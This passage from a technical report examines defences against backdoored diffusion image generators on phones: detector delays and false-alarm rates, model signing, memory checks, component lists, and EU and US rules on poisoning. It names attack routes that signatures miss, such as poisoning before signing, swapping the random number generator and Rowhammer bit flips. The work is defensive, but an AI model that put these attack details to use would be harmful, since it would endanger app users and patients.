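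### Delay and false alarms on a phone

Published runtime figures usually assume 50 denoising steps, but many phone models use four. If a phone makes a picture in two seconds and spends nearly all that time on denoising, each step takes about 0.5 seconds in a four-step model and 0.04 seconds in a 50-step model.

Zhai and colleagues count four generated pictures for UFID, or 200 steps in their tests. If one of them is the picture the user wanted, the other three add six seconds. NaviT2I runs the first step about seven times, which is about six more than the phone needs anyway. On a desktop RTX 3090 card, with 50-step generation, NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID. T2IShield's time includes making the picture, so the delay it adds is much smaller than 7.4 seconds. *Backdoor Sentinel* also uses steps that the phone runs anyway, and it needed an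 average of 8.3 of the 50 to decide.

| Check | Extra work | Delay, four-step model | Delay, 50-step model | Estimated false alarms in 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | three pictures | 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 8 |
| T2IShield | reading attention maps | small | small | 3 to 5 |
| NaviT2I | six denoiser steps | 3 seconds | 0.24 seconds | 6 |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | comparing predictions | small | small | 4 |
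| Mean and variance of the noise | simple arithmetic | negligible | negligible | almost none |

NaviT2I adds relatively little to the waiting time on a slow 50-step model but more than doubles it on a four-step one. For a prompt with 20 significant words, it would add ten seconds.

The false-alarm estimates for UFID and T2IShield come from the rates for the original Stable Diffusion. NaviT2I's threshold is 1.2 standard deviations above the average clean score, so about 11.5% of clean scores would exceed it if they followed a bell curve. *Backdoor Sentinel*'s scores separated clean from triggered VillanDiffusion prompts almost perfectly, but its threshold misclassified 3.8% of the prompts. If all those errors were clean prompts, as seems likely, the false-alarm rate was 7.6%.

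Even a false alarm rate of 1% would be annoying. Someone who makes 50 pictures a day would get a false alarm every two days on average, or about 180 a year. Every alarm would be false on a clean model, and even on a model with a backdoor, if one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, there would be about ten false alarms for each real one.

Instead of refusing a flagged prompt, an app could reword it slightly and generate a new picture, so a false alarm would delay the user by about two seconds. The developer could also collect flagged prompts from people who agree to share them. A real trigger would appear repeatedly in these prompts, while false alarms should involve many different words.

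Checks on the starting noise have far fewer false alarms. The app can draw the noise from the operating system's random source and add a test of the mean to the variance check described earlier. With limits of five standard errors, ordinary noise would fail one of the two tests about once in 50 years at 50 pictures a day. A typical latent for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture contains about 65,000 numbers, so the limit for its mean is about 0.02 above or below zero. A trigger that raised a tenth of the numbers by 1 would shift the mean by 0.1 and fail that test every time. Neither test detects trigger phrases.

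### What has been tested on phone models?

The studies of Diff-Cleanse, NaviT2I and *Backdoor Sentinel* used server or desktop graphics cards, and none reports a test on a phone or on a quantized diffusion model. *Quantization Blindspots* found that several detectors failed on quantized classifiers, so good results on full-precision diffusion models may not hold for quantized ones.

*Backdoor Sentinel* should be the easiest to add to an app, because it compares predictions that the denoiser already returns after each step. NaviT2I and T2IShield need values from inside the network, which a model compiled for a phone's neural processor may not provide. But a four-step model gives *Backdoor Sentinel* only three pairs of predictions to compare, and those predictions may differ greatly even for clean prompts. All of its tests used at least 20 steps.

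Quantization and different chips could also change the clean baseline. Running 500 clean prompts on one phone of each supported type is practical for a developer, since at two seconds per picture it would take about 17 minutes per phone.

NaviT2I may be more useful before release than on the phone. A developer could insert each of 50,000 words into an ordinary caption and rank the words by their NaviT2I scores. At 1.24 seconds per caption, this would take about 17 hours on one RTX 3090. The developer could then generate pictures for the highest-ranked words to separate real triggers from false alarms. This scan could miss triggers that are phrases or sentence structures. For an app with a fixed menu of prompts, like DreamLite's phone version, the developer can use the finished phone model to generate pictures for every prompt and look at them.

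## What do signing, secure updates and the law add?

A digital signature lets a phone check that its model file is the one the maker released. It can't show that the model was free of backdoors when the maker signed it. The laws on device security and AI require makers to manage and report security problems, but they don't set out a test for backdoors.

### How a signed model works

The maker first runs the model file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits. Changing a single weight changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The maker then uses a secret key to turn the hash $h$ into a signature $s$:

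$$h = H(\text{file}), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{secret}},\,h)$$

The phone holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. It hashes the file it received and accepts it only if

$$\mathrm{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\,H(\text{received file}),\,s\big) = \text{true}$$

In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, for signing models of any size or format. An image generator usually consists of several files, and the tool writes a manifest that lists the path and hash of each one, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. If someone replaces only the text encoder, its hash no longer matches the manifest and the whole model fails the check.

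The check also has to specify whose signature to accept. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person verifying a model specifies the signer's identity and the login service that confirms it. Without that step, a poisoned adapter could pass the check with a valid signature from the person who uploaded it, because anyone can sign a file.

A signature covers a model file's exact bytes, so it no longer matches once a developer quantizes or converts the model. The maker therefore has to sign every finished version, including the separate files that an app like JuZhou's downloads for each chip.

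Adoption is still early. OpenSSF published the signature format as a specification in June 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. But Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still lists the tool as alpha software. Phones also don't check these signatures automatically, so the app's developer has to add the check.

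### Which attacks does a signature stop?

An app should check the model at download and again at every load. The table shows what each check would catch.

| Attack | Check at download | Check at loading | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the file on the server | catches it | catches it | |
| Someone swaps the file on the phone | too early | catches it | |
| Someone poisons the model before signing | misses it | misses it | testing before release |
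| Someone replaces the random number generator | misses it | misses it | verifying the rest of the software |
| Someone flips bits in memory after loading | misses it | misses it | repeated checks, error-correcting memory |

Signatures work best against swapped files. If the publisher keeps the secret key off the model-sharing site, even an intruder with full control of the site can't sign a replacement. The app should hash the copy in memory that it will use. If it hashes the stored file and then reads it again, an attacker could change the file in between, much as in the diffusers flaw described earlier.

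The public key needs protection too. An attacker who rewrites the app, as in DeepPayload, can replace the key along with the model. Android limits this attack by blocking updates signed with a different key from the original app's, so the attacker would have to persuade people to install the altered version as a new app.

A model poisoned before signing passes every signature check. Most of the attacks in the earlier sections happen before signing, including poisoned training data, backdoored teacher models and malicious quantization tools. A signature can help such a model spread if users take it as a sign of safety. But the signature also makes a later investigation easier, because the maker can't plausibly deny having released the file.

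DiffusionHijack, which replaces the random number generator, leaves the model's hash unchanged. Verifying the whole app would catch it if the attacker changed the app after release. If the developer unknowingly included a malicious package before signing the app, the signature would still be valid.

Rowhammer changes the copy in memory after the check at loading. Repeating the full check before every picture would be slow, at the 20 seconds estimated earlier for DreamLite. A cheaper option is to check a random 1% of the memory pages each time, which would take about 0.2 seconds. If an attacker had altered 46 pages, the most that ROBBIN needed for ResNet-20, the chance of missing all of them would be

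$$0.99^{46} \approx 0.63$$

for one picture and about 1% after ten. The sampling has to be unpredictable, and the attacker could still affect the first few pictures. No one appears to have tested this on a phone.

### File formats that can't carry code

Some older model files are dangerous to open because they use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Loading such a file runs those instructions, including any an attacker has added. Safetensors, a newer format commonly used to share diffusion models, contains a short header with the name, shape and position of each grid of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only has to copy the numbers, without running instructions from the file.

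This removes one way to take over a developer's computer but does nothing about backdoors in the weights. It also protects only the weight file. The diffusers flaws allowed code to run from separate files in the same repository, so the weight format made no difference.

Model file formats for phones often store a model's structure as well as its weights, so a file with no conventional code can still contain an added network like DeepPayload's.

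### What phones already check

Android checks an app's signature when installing it. The signature covers any model packaged in the app, but not one the app downloads later into its private folder. Other apps can't access that folder, but the developer still has to check the download.

Verified boot protects the system software by having each startup stage check the next before running it, beginning with code the manufacturer built into the chip. Android then uses a tree of hashes to check blocks of the system as it reads them from storage. The same method could work for a downloaded model. DreamLite's 2,463 megabytes would make about 600,000 blocks of 4 kilobytes, with about 19 megabytes of hashes. The phone could check each block as it arrived instead of making the user wait for the whole file. On Apple devices, the sealed storage described earlier protects system models in a similar way.

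Verified boot has the same weakness as model signing. If malware gets into a phone's firmware before the manufacturer signs it, the phone will accept the firmware as genuine.

Many phones also have a protected area of memory that the main operating system can't read or write. Running the model there would stop a compromised app from changing it, but these areas are often small because they're meant for keys and fingerprints. Access controls alone don't stop Rowhammer. Error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit in a group and usually detect two, but three or more can get past it.

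### Keeping a list of parts and data

A component list records what went into a product. For an image generator on a phone, it would name the text encoder, the teacher model, the image decoder, the adapters and the main datasets, with a version and hash for each. If someone later found a backdoor in a popular text encoder, a maker with this list could identify the affected apps in minutes. Without it, the maker might not know which apps are affected, because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it, as OpenSSF points out.

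CycloneDX and SPDX are common formats for these lists. Sharif, in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not a standard, writes that component lists record a model's history but don't prove it. Signatures cover the stored model but not its training data or outputs, and encrypted downloads protect a file only until it arrives. To address these gaps, Sharif proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each output. Google (2025) also hopes to extend signing to datasets, which could automate much of the work after a compromise.

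Such records would show that a model came from a particular dataset, but not that the dataset was clean. A model poisoned by the clean-label attack described earlier would still have a complete and accurate record, because the developer did train on those pictures.

### Reporting attacks under EU law

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, including phones, home cameras and many apps. It excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules. The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. The duty to report attacks started earlier, on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

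Manufacturers have to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability.

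The reporting duties don't mention poisoning or backdoors, so applying them to a model takes some interpretation. TechTarget says severe incidents include introducing malicious code into a product, a description that fits a backdoor made only of weights poorly. But the Act's definition also covers incidents that damage a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions, so a swapped model in a product's update system would probably count. A backdoor that a researcher found and nobody had used might not need reporting.

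These duties also cover products that were on the market before the Act applies in full, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, adds that manufacturers must keep reporting after they stop supporting a product, but only have to fix vulnerabilities during the support period. The maker of a home camera that is no longer supported could therefore have to report an attack on its model without having to supply a clean replacement. It also does not have to search its old products for problems.

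### Poisoning in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to include measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article doesn't use the word "backdoor", but the Act defines model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, which describes a backdoored teacher or base model well. Article 15 also requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, which could cover tampering after release.

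Article 15 covers accidental errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that unwanted changes in a model's output can have malicious or innocent causes, in the model, its inputs or its training data. A manufacturer investigating why one lesion is missing from an image may therefore not know which paragraph applies.

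None of this binds medical device makers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of sensitive uses. Because a failure could endanger a patient, image restoration in a scanner would probably be high-risk if the device needs outside assessment. A sticker app or a phone's zoom normally would not be.

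If a maker lawfully sells the first unit of a scanner model before the 2028 date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It is unclear whether replacing a backdoored diffusion model would count as a significant change. If it did, makers would have a reason to delay the repair.

The rules for medical devices may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that Article 15 would then apply to these devices only if the Commission passed a further act. The European Parliament was due to vote on the device-law revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los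 reglamentos* (2026).

One new part of the AI Act does apply to ordinary phone apps. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For an app with another purpose, the ban applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the app lacks adequate safeguards, such as data cleaning or output filters. A hidden backdoor that produces such images might not be foreseeable at first, but that would be much harder to argue after a user had reported the trigger.

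### Medical devices in the United States

A US law, Section 524B, requires makers of "cyber devices" to plan for security problems, supply updates and provide a list of software components when they apply to sell a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained these duties in final guidance in February 2026, though the guidance itself is not binding. A cyber device contains software and can connect to the internet. The FDA counts a USB port as a possible connection, so most portable scanners would qualify.

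Section 524B doesn't mention poisoning, and its component list covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, not training data. The guidance lists an algorithm change as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's architecture, structure and connectivity stay the same. A new set of weights fits that description even if it contains a backdoor, so the maker might send the FDA less security information about it than about a change to the device's update system.

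A separate FDA draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), lists data poisoning among the threats to AI-enabled devices, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The document is not for implementation, and Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, still described it as a draft in October 2026.

In the draft, the FDA recommends that makers describe where their data came from, how they cleaned and stored it, and who labelled it. It favors several independent annotators, who could catch mismatched labels but not a faint pattern in correctly labelled pictures. It also asks makers to explain any synthetic data, and the explanation could reveal that they used a downloaded generator. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, which helps measure accuracy but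 makes a trigger planted at one hospital less likely to appear in the tests.

The draft isn't binding, but it already seems to influence reviews. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in FDA questions about topics like data poisoning, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. This report is based on one law firm's experience with its clients rather than a count of submissions.

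Makers can also get some model updates approved in advance by describing the planned changes and tests in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA covered in final guidance in August 2025. Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that makers must then carry out the changes exactly as planned. A plan for retraining on new scans might not cover an emergency switch to another base model, so a careful maker would prepare for that too.

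| Text | Status in December 2026 | Names poisoning or backdoors? | Whom it binds | Devices covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | reporting applies; main duties from December 2027 | not in the reporting duties | manufacturers selling in the EU | phones and home devices, not medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 15 | in force, but applies to medical devices only from August 2028 | data and model poisoning | providers of high-risk systems | many AI medical devices, few phone or home image tools |
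| Section 524B (US) | applies | no | makers seeking to sell cyber devices | connected medical hardware |
| FDA draft on AI devices | draft since January 2025 | data poisoning | nobody | medical hardware |
| NIST terminology | final since 2025 | both | nobody | any AI system |

The NIST terminology, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives the clearest definitions of these attacks. Makers can use it to decide which threats to test for, but it imposes no legal obligations.

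### From choosing a model to withdrawing it

The table sets out what a maker could do at each stage. Few of the steps that rest on experiments have evidence from phones.

| Stage | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a base model | verify the publisher's signature and record each part's version and hash | general security practice |
| Collecting data | remove mismatched captions and keep a fixed copy of the dataset | general practice; clean-label attacks can evade it |
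| Distilling | check the teacher for backdoors before copying its outputs | experiments on inheritance in classifiers and language models |
| Quantizing | repeat the process with a trusted copy of the tool and compare the files | general practice |
| Testing | search for triggers and generate pictures with the finished phone version | detector experiments on diffusion models, but on server or desktop graphics cards |
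| Releasing | sign every file and build the public key into the app | general practice |
| Loading | check the copy in memory | experiments on classifiers on a desktop computer |
| Generating | take noise from the operating system and check its statistics | experiments on diffusion models on workstations |
| Repairing | prune or retrain, quantize again and repeat the tests | repair experiments on full-precision diffusion models |
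| Withdrawing | block the old version and send a replacement | general practice |

A bad model can keep reaching users after the maker deletes it from the server, because its signature remains valid and someone who could interfere with downloads could keep sending it. The maker should therefore sign a version number with each model and have the app refuse anything below a minimum version. The app also has to store that minimum where an attacker can't lower it.

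A phone that works offline won't receive the new minimum. The maker could give each model a permit that expires after, say, 30 days unless the app renews it online. That would limit how long a withdrawn model stayed in use, but people who were offline for longer would lose the feature. That matters little for a sticker app, but a portable scanner in a remote clinic should switch to a conventional reconstruction method instead of shutting down.

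Medical device makers also need to deal with the images that a bad model has already produced. If the scanner stores the model's version and hash with every scan, a hospital can find the affected patients. If the hospital has also kept the raw measurements, it can reconstruct those scans with another method before calling any patients back.
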